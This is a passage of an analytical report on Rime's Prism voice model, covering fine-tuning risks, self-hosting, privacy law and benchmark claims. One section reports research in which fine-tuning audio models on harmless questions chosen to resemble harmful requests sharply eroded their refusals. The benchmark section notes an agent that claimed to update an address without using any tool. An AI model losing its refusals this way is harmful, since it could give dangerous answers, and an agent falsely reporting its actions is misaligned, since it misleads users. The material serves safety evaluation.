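A model can also lose general skills that the new examples don't exercise. Roh and colleagues gave three fine-tuned models a spoken reasoning test before and after training. Kimi-Audio's average score fell from 63.7% to 58.4% and Audio Flamingo 3's from 52.5% to 48.5%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rose from 59.5% to 60.2%. Kimi-Audio fell further on puzzles about who is lying, from 68.0% to 51.6%. All three used LoRA at rank 16 or below, so adding only a small number of weights doesn't always prevent forgetting. Mixing general conversations into the training set can help, and Rime has plenty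 of them.

Prism could also repeat private details that survive the cleaning. Kyutai counts nine tokens per frame in training, one for text and eight for sound, which matches the agent's side alone and suggests that its model is trained to produce only that side. If Prism works similarly, the details most at risk are the ones that employees read aloud, as in "I have your address as 14 Mill Lane", because the model is trained to produce those exact words. It is unlikely to repeat word for word a detail that occurs once in 600 hours, but repeated training passes and customers who call every week make this more likely.

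To test whether the finished model can repeat account numbers from its training calls, a company can plant an invented one in a few calls and then try to get the model to say it. If the model does, it could probably repeat real ones too.

### How harmless recordings can weaken refusals

A company would expect a model trained on harmless calls to stay as safe as before. Roh and colleagues tested that assumption on three models with about 7 billion weights each: Kimi-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3. Rafael Valle, now Rime's chief scientist, co-wrote the Audio Flamingo 3 paper, so Rime should know this kind of model well.

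The researchers fine-tuned the models on four harmless datasets of questions with answers or short reasoning tasks. The main one has 6,083 spoken factual questions in 11 English accents. They then played each model harmful requests in a synthetic voice, 520 from the AdvBench benchmark and 939 from the SafetyBench benchmark. A separate program judged whether the text of each answer was harmful.

Some training sets were random samples. For others, Roh and colleagues converted every recording, or its transcript, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and measured how close it was to the harmful requests:

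$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

A distance of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction. They kept the harmless questions with the smallest distance to any harmful request. A person reading them would find nothing suspicious. In one of the embeddings, "When was the polio vaccine developed?" was closest to a request for instructions on hacking a corporate network.

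| Harmful AdvBench requests that the model answered | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.62% | 7.69% | 0.19% |
| After training on a random quarter of the questions | 5.38% | 13.85% | 5.19% |
| After training on a random three quarters | 32.69% | 24.62% | 10.96% |
| Highest result with the closest questions | 87.12% | 32.12% | 37.69% |

Kimi-Audio went from answering 24 of the 520 AdvBench requests to answering 453, or 87.12%, the most extreme result in the study. The same version of the model answered 26.30% of the SafetyBench requests, up from 14.16%. When trained on the closest half of the questions instead of the closest quarter, Kimi-Audio answered 27.50% of the AdvBench requests. It also had the most aggressive training, with five passes instead of three and ten times the learning rate of Audio Flamingo 3, so the gap between the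 models may partly reflect these training settings.

The random samples are closer to what an ordinary company would use, and their results are still worrying. Across the three models, three sample sizes and two benchmarks, harmful answers increased in 15 of 18 cases.

To find out why, Roh and colleagues compared the internal states of two of the models when they refused a request and when they complied. They used the difference to measure how close each model was to refusing. In a late layer of Audio Flamingo 3, this measure fell from about 186 to about 8 after training on three quarters of the questions. The part that processes sound hadn't changed, because they had frozen it. They conclude that the model still recognizes a harmful request but no longer responds by refusing. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-Omni, because its measure relies on the only request it had complied with before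 training.

The effect of training on audio rather than text also differed between models. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 20.19% of the harmful requests after training on audio of the closest quarter of the questions, but only 2.12% after training on the transcripts. Qwen2.5-Omni answered more of them after training on the transcripts, at 16.35% compared with 9.42% for the audio. A company therefore can't infer how safe a voice model will be from a text model trained on the same data.

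### Which remedies worked

The simplest remedy was a written instruction to refuse illegal, harmful or dangerous requests. Roh and colleagues added it to one badly affected version of each model. The rate of harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 65.58% to zero for Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to zero for Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.09% to 0.58% for Qwen2.5-Omni. They did not try it on the version that had reached 87.12%. Even with the instruction, Qwen2.5-Omni still gave harmful answers to 5.92% of SafetyBench requests, compared with 3.41% before any fine-tuning.

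Training instead on the questions farthest from the harmful requests made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than the original in all 12 comparisons, but made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe in 11 of 12. Training on examples with written reasoning steps did little harm to either model, perhaps because they could detect a harmful request while working through it.

When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the training questions that had produced the 87.12% result, the figure fell to 0.96%. With traffic noise, it fell to 18.46%. Real phone calls are also noisy, which might protect a model trained on them, but this was a small experiment on one model.

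### What this means for Prism

Nobody has published a test of Prism's refusals before and after fine-tuning, and Prism could behave differently from the three tested models for several reasons. All three have a separate component for processing sound, but Rime hasn't said whether Prism has one or, if so, whether Rime freezes it in training. The experiments used short questions and answers, while a phone call has many turns. Rime could also have trained Prism directly to refuse spoken requests, whereas the tested models learned to refuse mainly from text. Roh and colleagues think this made the models' refusals of spoken requests fragile.

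A shop's phone agent will rarely be asked for hacking instructions. The important requests for it to refuse are more ordinary, such as reading out an address to someone who can't prove who they are, recommending a dose, or waiving a fee because the caller insists. The study didn't cover these refusals, but the same mechanism could well affect them. In most recorded calls, the employee does what the customer asks, so a model fine-tuned on 9,000 of them is trained mostly on examples of agreeing to requests.

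The risk may be greater in healthcare and finance than in other industries. Pharmacy callers often ask how many tablets are safe to take, and bank callers often ask to move money quickly. By the study's measure, these calls are probably closer to harmful requests than a pizza order is. Removing the closest calls would also remove the ones the company most needs the model to learn from.

Prism has two features that should help. A company can give it written instructions, and the instruction to refuse worked well on all three models. The guardrails on the text of a reply are also separate from the weights, so fine-tuning wouldn't weaken them, at least if they use fixed rules or a different model.

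The most useful precaution is to play the same spoken requests to the model before and after every round of fine-tuning, including ordinary requests that an employee would have to refuse. If the tuned model correctly refuses all 300 of 300 different requests of this kind, the company can be about 95% confident that the model would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 similar requests. With only 30 requests, the company could be equally confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10.

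## Running Prism on a company's own servers

Rime says in its launch release that customers can run Prism "entirely within their own infrastructure", either on-premises or in a private cloud. But in late November 2026, Rime still presented Prism to developers as an API. The company offered self-hosting for "supported models" and named Coda as one of them.

### One call in three arrangements

Suppose the customer with the double charge calls a shop that uses the public version of Prism. The shop's phone software streams the caller's voice to Rime's servers. When Prism needs the payment records, the shop's software looks them up and sends them to Rime too. Encryption protects this data in transit, but the model can only process decrypted audio, so Rime's administrators, or an intruder with their access, could in principle copy the whole call. Rime also holds the weights, including those of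 any version it has fine-tuned for the shop.

What Rime keeps after a call depends on its policy. Rime's *Privacy and compliance* says that by default the company collects only character counts and doesn't train on customer data. Character counts are a natural measure for text-to-speech but a strange one for a model that takes in sound, so a buyer should ask how the policy applies to Prism. Customers can also opt in to retention, which lets Rime keep content to investigate support problems and improve speech quality, but not to train models.

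In a private cloud, the shop rents machines and runs Rime's software in its own account, so the audio no longer goes to Rime. The cloud provider still owns the hardware and could reach the data, depending on how the shop encrypts it. Rime already supports something close to this for text-to-speech, with ready-made settings for Baseten, a company that rents out computing power for AI models.

When a company runs Prism on its own servers, everything is on its machines, including the model's weights. Rime then bears the risk that the company could try to copy the weights.

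| | Rime's cloud | Private cloud | On-premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's voice and reply text | Rime's servers | Machines the company rents | The company's machines |
| Logs | Rime's servers and the company's | The company's rented storage | The company's storage |
| Model weights | Rime's servers | Machines the company rents | The company's machines |
| Who could read the call | Rime, its hosting provider and the company | The company and, in principle, the cloud provider | The company |

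### How Rime delivers its other models

Rime's self-hosted text-to-speech models are the best guide to how an on-premises Prism might work. To run one, the customer downloads a container, a package that holds the model and the programs it needs. For Mist, Rime asks for an NVIDIA T4, L4, A10 or better graphics card, 8 virtual processors, 32 GiB of memory and 50 GB of storage. Customers have to ask Rime which card Coda needs. In the spring of 2026, Rime required a more powerful card for Arcana, either an A100 or a 40-gigabyte share of an H100.

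Until recently, this software also needed a connection to Rime to verify its license and report usage, and Rime told customers with an earlier two-container setup to open their firewalls for it. The current version checks the license on the customer's machine at startup. It still sends Rime usage counts, normally in one report an hour, which could show how busy a phone line is, but the text and audio stay with the customer. If the connection fails, speech continues and the software stores up to 168 reports, a week's worth, before it discards the oldest. Inworld, a competitor, advertises on-premises speech with "No outbound data transfer", suitable for sites with no internet connection.

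Clifford promised in the launch release that Prism "becomes yours", but Rime's current text-to-speech software won't start with an expired license. If Prism works the same way, a customer whose contract has ended could be unable to restart a model that was trained on its own calls and is stored on its own disks.

Self-hosting gives customers more control over when a model changes. When Rime retired Arcana in August 2026, it moved cloud customers to Coda automatically. On-premises customers could keep running Arcana but stopped receiving security patches, so the risk of keeping the old model grew over time.

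Rime mentions "a Prism image" in passing in its changelog, but has published no hardware list, download address or licensing instructions for Prism.

### What "entirely" would include

Even if a company ran Prism entirely on its own servers, a caller's voice would still travel through at least one phone company. Many businesses also connect calls to their software through a platform such as SignalWire or Vapi, and if that platform runs in its owner's cloud, the audio passes through there too.

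The tools can also send data outside the company's servers. When Prism looks up the two $40 payments, the request may go to a billing service on the internet. A guardrail that uses another company's language model would send out the text of every reply. Prism also produces live captions of the caller's words, and Rime hasn't said whether the main model or a separate recognizer writes them. A separate recognizer would have to be in the package too, or the caller's audio would be sent outside for captioning.

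The biggest question about whether Prism can run "entirely" on a company's own servers is where the fine-tuning happens. If Rime does the training on its own machines, the customer first has to send it thousands of recorded calls. A hospital could then run Prism on its own servers while Rime's servers hold copies of its patients' voices. To avoid this, Rime would need to supply the training software as well as the finished model.

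### Estimating the hardware

Prism's size is unknown, so any hardware estimate has to be based on another model. Moshi, for example, has 7 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, the weights alone need 14 gigabytes of memory.

Each live call needs more memory. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every frame, a transformer stores two lists of numbers per layer for each frame it has processed. Across Moshi's 32 layers, if each list has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes, one frame takes

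$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 524{,}288 \text{ bytes}$$

or about half a megabyte. A four-minute call has 3,000 frames and therefore needs 1.57 gigabytes.

| Memory on the graphics card | Four-minute calls that fit at once |
|---|---|
| 16 GB | 1 |
| 24 GB | 6 |
| 40 GB | 16 |
| 80 GB | 41 |

These are upper limits, because the codec and other programs also need memory. Many newer models share the stored lists between parts of a layer, which can cut the memory each call needs severalfold.

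Suppose the shop takes 10,000 four-minute calls a month, over 22 days of 10 hours each. On average, three calls are in progress, and perhaps six in a busy hour. Calls don't arrive evenly, so the shop needs room for more than six. Phone engineers use the Erlang B formula to calculate the share of calls that arrive when every place is taken:

$$B = \frac{A^N / N!}{\sum_{k=0}^{N} A^k / k!}$$

$A$ is the average number of calls in progress and $N$ is the number of places. With $A = 6$ and $N = 13$, about one call in 200 arrives when every place is taken. Thirteen calls and the weights need 34.4 gigabytes, which fits on a 40-gigabyte card like the one Rime required for Arcana. The shop would want a second card in case the first fails.

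The card also has to be fast enough to read the weights and the stored lists at least once every 80 milliseconds, which means 430 gigabytes per second for 13 full-length calls. An L4, which is good enough for Mist, can read about 300 gigabytes per second, so it would be too slow even with more memory. A good laptop can be enough for a single conversation. Block says its full-duplex model Dessa runs on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip, though Dessa is a research preview and not a customer service agent.

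If Prism had 30 billion weights, they would take 60 gigabytes at the same precision. Training needs more memory. Adjusting all 7 billion weights with common settings takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes, which is more than a single 80-gigabyte card holds. Low-rank adaptation needs far less memory.

A company with its own servers also has to plan for sudden peaks in demand, which a cloud vendor can spread across machines shared by many customers. In November, Rime improved Coda's performance during bursts of requests on an H100, but the slowest 1% of requests still took at least 683 milliseconds to produce any sound.

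### What SOC 2 and HIPAA cover

Neither SOC 2 nor HIPAA compliance, both of which Rime advertises for a self-hosted Prism, is a property of a model.

SOC 2 is an auditor's report on an organization's controls, such as who can open customer data and how the organization responds to a break-in. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. Deepgram's *Data Privacy Compliance* describes the company's audit as an evaluation of the controls that protect data it processes in the cloud, so a report of that kind gives little information about a server in a customer's building.

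HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and other healthcare organizations, along with contractors that handle patient information for them. The US health department doesn't certify products as compliant. A hospital that sends calls to Rime's cloud needs a business associate agreement, which Rime offers to sign. This contract limits what Rime may do with patient information and requires it to report breaches. If Rime only supplies software and never has access to patient information, it generally doesn't count as a business associate, and the hospital itself has to control how the information is used and report breaches.

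Rime says it became HIPAA compliant in February 2024 and received SOC 2 Type II certification in May 2025, well before Prism came out. A later audit may cover Prism, so a buyer should ask for the latest report and check which systems it includes.

A company that runs Prism on its own servers also takes on much of the security work. Rime's text-to-speech software doesn't check who is sending it requests, so the customer has to put a gateway in front of it to check senders and encrypt connections. The customer also has to limit which employees can open recordings, keep access records, make backups and detect intrusions. Updates can increase the hardware requirements. One of Rime's November releases for Coda needed about 400 MiB more graphics memory, which could be too much for a nearly full card.

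Running Prism on its own servers is routine work for a large hospital with an experienced security team, but a small clinic could easily make its patients' data less safe by moving it from a competent vendor to a badly maintained server.

### Taylor v. ConverseNow

In California, whether an AI phone agent counts as a wiretap may depend on who can use the caller's words. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano and gave an automated voice a name, address and credit card number. According to the complaint, Taylor believed that only Domino's was on the line. The voice came from ConverseNow, which also handles drive-through orders and text messages for restaurants, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). Taylor sued ConverseNow in January 2025 under two sections of the California Invasion of Privacy Act.

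Section 631 prohibits intercepting a call without the consent of everyone on it. The parties to a call are exempt, since they can't secretly listen to their own conversation. ConverseNow argued that it was an extension of Domino's, like a tape recorder on the restaurant's desk.

Courts disagree about when a vendor counts as a mere tool. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws* describes the split in a similar case over Google's call center software. Under the "extension" test, a vendor is a third party only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes, while under the "capability" test it only has to be able to. The court in the Google case also refused to dismiss the claims.

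In the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (11 August 2025), Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California chose the capability test. ConverseNow's own website and privacy policy hurt its case. The website advertised a "self-learning system" that improved by processing millions of conversations, and the policy allowed the company to use the information to improve its products.

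Illston also cited a case against Salesforce over its chat software. The first complaint failed because it didn't show that Salesforce could use the chats for anything except serving its client. The claim went ahead after the plaintiff added details of how Salesforce trained AI models on the chats.

Section 632 prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. ConverseNow argued that nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston answered that Taylor had also shared personal and financial details, which was enough at this stage to treat the call as confidential.

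The order didn't find that ConverseNow broke the law, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Other courts don't have to follow Illston's choice of test. *Extra Large PII-zza* (Privacy World, December 2025) still described the case as a class action that could proceed, though the parties may have settled or won further rulings since then.

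Privacy World puts the damages at $5,000 or more per violation, with no need to prove harm, so 1,000 unlawful calls could cost at least $5 million. A California bill, SB 690, would restrict some private lawsuits under the same act, but Duane Morris describes it as a limit on claims about online tracking, which fall under a different section.

### What self-hosting changes in law

When Prism runs in Rime's cloud, Rime's policy of not training on customer data by default should help it under the extension test. The policy is less certain to help under the capability test, because a court could consider what Rime is able to do with the calls as well as what it promises. Deepgram would have a harder argument about customers who keep its standard settings, since it includes their audio in its model improvement program unless they opt out.

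If a company hosts Prism itself and no sound or text reaches Rime, Rime has nothing to use for its own purposes. This is the strongest legal argument for self-hosting, and it would probably succeed under either test. The argument is weaker if the company sends Rime recordings for fine-tuning, though a model that serves only that company is still fairly close to a tool. If Rime also used the calls to improve its base model, its position would look much more like ConverseNow's. No court has ruled on Prism, so this is only an inference from the order.

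Self-hosting doesn't remove the need for consent. Section 632 requires all parties to consent to the recording of a confidential call, so a shop that keeps its own recordings still has to tell its California callers at the start. Privacy World writes that Taylor and Domino's could each have recorded the other, but that describes the exemption in Section 631, not the rule in Section 632.

Consent to a recording may not cover training either. A shop with 10,000 old calls may have told callers it was recording them "for quality purposes". They could reasonably have expected a supervisor to listen, but not a company to use their conversations to train a machine that answers the phone. Keeping the calls in the building helps with security but doesn't change what the callers agreed to. The shop's lawyers would have to decide whether the old notice is enough, and starting with calls made after a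 clearer notice would be safer.

Consent is also hard to withdraw after training. If a caller asks the shop to delete a recording, the shop can erase the file, but the call's effect on the weights remains. The only sure way to remove it is to fine-tune the base model again without that call.

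## How Prism scored on customer-service tests

Rime's evidence that Prism handles calls better than its rivals comes from a score on τ-Voice, a public benchmark of simulated customer-service calls, and the trial on real calls with Revmo.

Rime reports that Prism completed 56.6% of the tasks on τ-Voice, 17 to 30 percentage points more than live voice models from OpenAI and Google that do no extra reasoning before they answer. On the telecom tasks alone, Prism completed 82.5%, compared with 45.6% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1. Rime's launch release omits these scores and relies on the Revmo trial instead.

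### What an agent has to do to pass

τ-Voice comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, describe a set of 278 tasks: 114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecom. The retail callers return, exchange or cancel orders, often several in one call, and some change their minds halfway through. The airline callers want to change or cancel flights, and the telecom callers have problems with plans, bills and services. In each domain, the agent gets a written policy and software tools that can look up and change records in a database.

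GPT-4.1, a language model, writes the simulated caller's lines, and a speech synthesizer speaks them. The call advances in 200-millisecond slices. The caller and the agent exchange sound in each slice, so both can talk at once. The call's clock is separate from real time, so GPT-4.1 can take as long as it needs to write the next line. Every two seconds of call time, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt the agent or say "mm-hm".

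Ray and colleagues tested the agents in two conditions. In the clean condition, the caller has an American accent, phones from a quiet place and never interrupts. In the realistic condition, callers have a range of accents, phone from streets and noisy rooms, cough, interrupt, and sometimes talk to someone nearby. The test software for this condition also muffles the voice at times, as if the caller had turned away from the phone, and drops about 2% of the sound. Both conditions compress the voice to the quality of an ordinary phone line.

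After the call, a program compares the database with the one correct final state, and a language model checks whether the agent gave the caller the required information. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent completes when it tries each one once, with no credit for partly completed tasks.

### One call about a jigsaw puzzle

In one retail task, a caller wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. Ray and colleagues give a timeline of this call, about three minutes long, with Google's Gemini Live as the agent.

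The agent makes its first mistake after eight seconds, when it says "Hello!" over the caller's first sentence. A minute later, it asks which problem to deal with first. The caller cuts in with "Jigsaw first", and the agent rightly stops talking, but then it stays silent for five seconds until the caller speaks again. At 82 seconds, the caller says "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent breaks off its own question to answer "Sure, take your time." Half a minute later, it reads out an order number, asks whether it is right, and talks over the caller's "Yeah, that's it." The agent does correctly keep talking when the caller says "mm-hmm" during a question about 500-piece puzzles.

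None of this affects the grade directly. The agent passes if the database ends up with the right puzzle on the order and the right address on file. Even if the call is pleasant, an agent that exchanges the puzzle but leaves the wrong address on file fails.

Ray and colleagues score conversational behavior separately from task completion, and the two scores can differ widely. In their realistic condition, xAI's model completed the most tasks but interrupted callers about 84 times per 100 turns. A high τ-Voice score is therefore not evidence that Prism avoids interrupting callers.

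### Voice models in March 2026

When Ray and colleagues published their first results, GPT-5, a text model that reasons before it answers, completed 85% of the tasks in writing. The voice agents completed 31 to 51% in clean sound and 26 to 38% in realistic sound. For the voice models below, the clean score comes first and the realistic score second:

| Domain | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI voice | Google voice | xAI voice |
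|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 71%, 45% | 45%, 30% | 48%, 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 48%, 40% | 28%, 30% | 46%, 36% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 28%, 21% | 20%, 18% | 58%, 40% |
| All | 85% | 54% | 49%, 35% | 31%, 26% | 51%, 38% |

Reasoning seems to matter most in telecom. GPT-4.1, which answers without a reasoning step, came within 5 points of GPT-5 in retail but trailed it by 56 in telecom.

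Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the clean retail calls. Background noise and line faults lowered scores by only 4 points on average, interruptions and other turn-taking problems by 7, and accents by 10. The effect of accents varied widely between models, with xAI's losing 18 points and Google's losing 1. The accents were all synthetic, so results for real speakers could differ.

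Two raters also went through 91 failed calls to find the first serious mistake in each. They looked separately at 43 failures on tasks that text models could do but most voice models failed even with clean audio. Of these, 13 began with faulty logic by the agent and 10 with mishearing. Identity checks caused the most trouble. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't open the account.

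In another call, the agent said it had updated a shipping address without using any tool to do so. Prism's text-first design could help with this kind of error by letting a guardrail check the tool-call record before the caller hears "I've updated your address" and block the sentence if there is no matching entry.

### Working back from 56.6%

Rime published its figures without stating the sound condition, the number of runs or the models' settings, each of which can change a score by several points. Simple arithmetic can recover a little of this information.

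The telecom set in the paper has 114 tasks. Prism's 82.5% is 94 of 114, and GPT-Live-1's 45.6% is 52 of 114, so both scores fit a single run. They could also be averages of three runs, but the chance that both averages would equal a whole number of tasks is about one in nine.

The overall scores in the paper are simple means of the three domains, so the airline's 50 tasks count for as much as telecom's 114. If Rime calculated Prism's total in the same way, the average of its retail and airline scores is

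$$\frac{3 \times 56.6 - 82.5}{2} = 43.65$$

or about 44%. If Rime counted every task equally instead, the other 164 tasks would average about 39%. But one run can't give 56.6% by that method, because 157 tasks out of 278 is 56.5% and 158 is 56.8%. The simple mean is the better guess.

A score of 44% outside telecom is ordinary. OpenAI's model in the March results, gpt-realtime-1.5, averaged 42.5% on retail and airline tasks in realistic sound and 59.5% in clean sound. If Rime also used realistic sound, Prism leads that model by about 21 points overall, and about 20 of those points come from telecom. Prism's retail score would be more useful than its overall score to the shop with the double-charged customer.

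I can think of two explanations for such a lopsided result, neither of them established.

Retail calls depend heavily on names, email addresses and order numbers, so Prism may follow procedures better than it hears spelled-out details. Alternatively, its training may have included tasks like these, since Sierra publishes the tasks and policies and any developer can train a model on them or on close imitations. Nothing suggests that Rime did so, but a run on unpublished telecom tasks would show which explanation is right.

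The 37-point gap between Prism and GPT-Live-1 on the telecom tasks is too large to plausibly be luck. With 114 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 points either way for Prism and 9 for GPT-Live-1. The margin on Prism's overall score is about 6 points.

### Where Prism would rank

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs τ-Voice on most of the commercial voice models. Prism was absent from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in mid-November 2026. It was still absent a week later from the Chinese edition, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*. The following table places Rime's own figure among a selection of the firm's scores:

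| Model | τ-Voice tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra in the background, medium effort | 74.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live with Extended Thinking | 68.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol in the background, low effort | 59.3% |
| Prism, as reported by Rime | 56.6% |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 56.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% |
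| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 26.2% |

Prism would come sixth on this leaderboard. Its reported lead of 17 to 30 points closely matches the gaps between its score and those of GPT-Realtime-1.5 (17.8 points) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal (30.4), so Rime may well have taken its rivals' scores from the leaderboard.

Restricting the comparison to models without extra reasoning removes most of the strongest competitors. Gemini 3.8 Live's score rises from 30.1% to 68.6% when a developer turns on Extended Thinking. The restriction is fair if Prism also answers without a reasoning step and if reasoning would make callers wait too long. The second condition is doubtful, since Phonic 1 has the highest score in the table and starts speaking almost as quickly as Prism.

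The telecom comparison with GPT-Live-1 is also selective, because both versions of GPT-Live-1 that Artificial Analysis tested scored higher overall than Prism. The 45.6% telecom score almost certainly isn't from the version with Astra. To reach 74.5% overall, that version would have needed to average 89% in the other two domains, more than GPT-5 scored when tested in writing. If the telecom score is from the version with Sol, that version averaged about 66% in retail and airline, 22 points above Prism. The Sol version's overall lead over Prism is 2.7 points, which could be chance, particularly as Artificial Analysis had run that version only once.

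Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best voice score on this benchmark rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, and attributes the largest jump to an xAI reasoning model. By those figures, Prism's 56.6% in October was about 10 points below a score another company had reached six months earlier.

Different testers don't always get the same score for a model, though. The xAI model that Sierra scored at 67% seems to be the one Artificial Analysis lists as Grok Voice 1.0, with 52.1%. This 15-point difference is almost as large as the low end of Prism's claimed lead. If Rime ran Prism itself and copied the other scores, part of that lead could come from differences in how the two firms ran the test.

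According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the new edition of the benchmark, τ-Voice 2.0, has 50 tasks in each domain and uses a newer model to play the caller, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Rime's 82.5% can't come from this edition, because neither one run of 50 tasks nor an average of three runs can produce that score. The new edition also gives GPT-Live-1 extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool calls to its background model. Rime would have to run Prism again to place it on the new charts.

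### Succeeding on every try

A company that puts an agent on its phone line needs to know how often the agent fails on a request it has handled correctly before. Pass@1 can't tell it. The earlier text version of the benchmark introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* defines as the probability that an agent succeeds in every one of $k$ independent tries at the same task. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$ and there are $n$ tasks, then

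$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^k$$

Given Prism's score of 56.6%, its pass^3 could be anywhere from 18% to 56.6%. It would be 56.6% if Prism always succeeded on 56.6% of the tasks and always failed on the rest, and 18% (0.566 cubed) if it had a 56.6% chance on every task. For the telecom tasks, the range is 56% to 82.5%.

The first kind of agent is much easier to manage. A company can find out which requests it fails on and send those callers to an employee. With the second kind, the company can't rely much on a successful test call, because the same request may fail the next day.

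Artificial Analysis runs the test three times and averages the results. This makes the score steadier, but it doesn't measure whether the agent succeeds every time, because a task completed in two of three runs counts as two thirds of a success. The firm is stricter in τ-Entity, a newer test in which the agent phones someone to collect a single detail, such as an address or the name of a medication. The agent gets credit only if it records the detail correctly in all three sound conditions: ordinary, with heavy line noise, and with heavy speech effects. τ-Entity would be a useful test for Prism, given Rime's interest in healthcare.

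### A caller who reads instead of listening

The simulated caller in τ-Voice receives the agent's words as text instead of audio, so that speech-recognition errors don't affect the results. Ray and colleagues think this makes little difference, because their raters could understand the agent in all 91 failed calls they reviewed.

The shortcut matters more for a model that writes its reply before speaking it. If Prism wrote "forty dollars" but slurred the amount aloud, the simulated caller would still read "forty dollars" and carry on. The score covers Prism's speech recognition, decisions and written words, but not faults in its voice, which only a real listener would catch.

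The caller is also more patient than most people and has a perfect memory. The tools return results instantly, so the test leaves out the silences that slow lookups cause on live calls. τ-Voice also doesn't measure whether the agent sounds kind or the caller was satisfied. A trial on real calls is valuable because of these gaps.

### The Revmo trial

Revmo's agents seem to take orders by phone, judging by what Rime measured. Rime says in its launch release that a fine-tuned Prism raised "both order confirmations & pickup methods" from 68% with OpenAI's model to 100%, and the share of calls without dead air from 66% to 88%.

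Rime doesn't define the first measure. An order confirmation could mean that the agent repeated the order and the customer agreed, or that the order reached the restaurant or shop. The pickup method is presumably how the customer wants to collect it. Rime may have counted calls that included both the order confirmation and the pickup method, since two separate measures would seldom have exactly the same values for both models. An agent can also confirm an order it has misheard, and the release doesn't include a figure for correct orders.

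| Measure | OpenAI's model | Fine-tuned Prism | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmations and pickup methods | 68% | 100% | 32 | 32 ÷ 68 = 47% |
| Calls without dead air | 66% | 88% | 22 | 22 ÷ 66 = 33% |

Neither gain reaches the 50% lead over other speech-to-speech models that Rime claims in its headline. A 50% improvement on a score of 68% is impossible on this measure, because a perfect score is only 47% higher. Rime may have rounded up. It may also have been referring to τ-Voice, since 56.6% is 49% higher than the 38.0% that Artificial Analysis gives for GPT-Realtime-2.1 Minimal. Rime doesn't explain the number in the release, and the plural "models" is hard to reconcile with a trial against only one.

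### What 100% means without a number of calls

Without the number of calls, the 100% is hard to interpret because, as with tests of refusals, a short run without failures rules out only high failure rates. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of no failures in $n$ calls is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

| Calls with Prism, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
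|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

Twenty calls are too few to rule out that Prism fails to confirm one order in seven. For a restaurant that takes 100 phone orders a day, that would leave about 14 unconfirmed.

The percentages offer a weak clue about the size of the trial. If Rime calculated both of the OpenAI model's scores from the same set of calls and rounded to whole numbers, the set must have included at least 38 calls, because no smaller number can give both 66% and 68%. Prism's scores set almost no minimum, because seven calls out of eight rounds to 88%.

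The uncertainty in the dead-air result also depends on the number of calls. With 50 calls for each model, the true gain could be from about 6 to 38 points. With 500 each, the range would narrow to 17 to 27. These ranges assume the two models received similar calls. If one model answered during the Friday evening rush and the other on quiet afternoons, a larger sample wouldn't correct for that difference. Rime hasn't said how Revmo divided the calls.

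For comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* is based on live calls in which people try the same task with two models, such as ordering two pizzas and a side for less than $45, without knowing which model is which. GPT-Realtime-1.5 has a task success rate of 85.1% there, with a 95% interval from 80.8% to 88.6%. The interval helps readers judge how far to trust the score, but Rime's 100% comes without one.

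### A tuned model against an unnamed one

Even with thousands of calls, the trial couldn't separate the quality of Prism's base model from the effect of fine-tuning. Let $b$ be the score that Prism would have reached on order confirmations before any tuning. The gain of 32 points then has two parts:

$$100 - 68 = (100 - b) + (b - 68)$$

The first part is what fine-tuning added, and the second is the base model's lead over OpenAI's. If $b$ is 95, the base model was already 27 points better than OpenAI's and tuning added only 5. If $b$ is 60, the base model was 8 points worse and tuning added 40. A company could skip preparing its recordings in the first case, but in the second it would have to prepare them before Prism was any use to it.

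It matters as much which model Prism was compared with, and Rime calls it only "OpenAI's GPT" and a "frontier consumer model". OpenAI's voice models score from 15.1% to 74.5% on the τ-Voice leaderboard, so beating an old or small one would mean little. In the Arena, whose tasks include taking food orders, every OpenAI model completed at least 76% of the tasks. The 68% confirmation rate measures something different, but it raises the possibility that Revmo's version of the OpenAI agent used an old model or had poor instructions.

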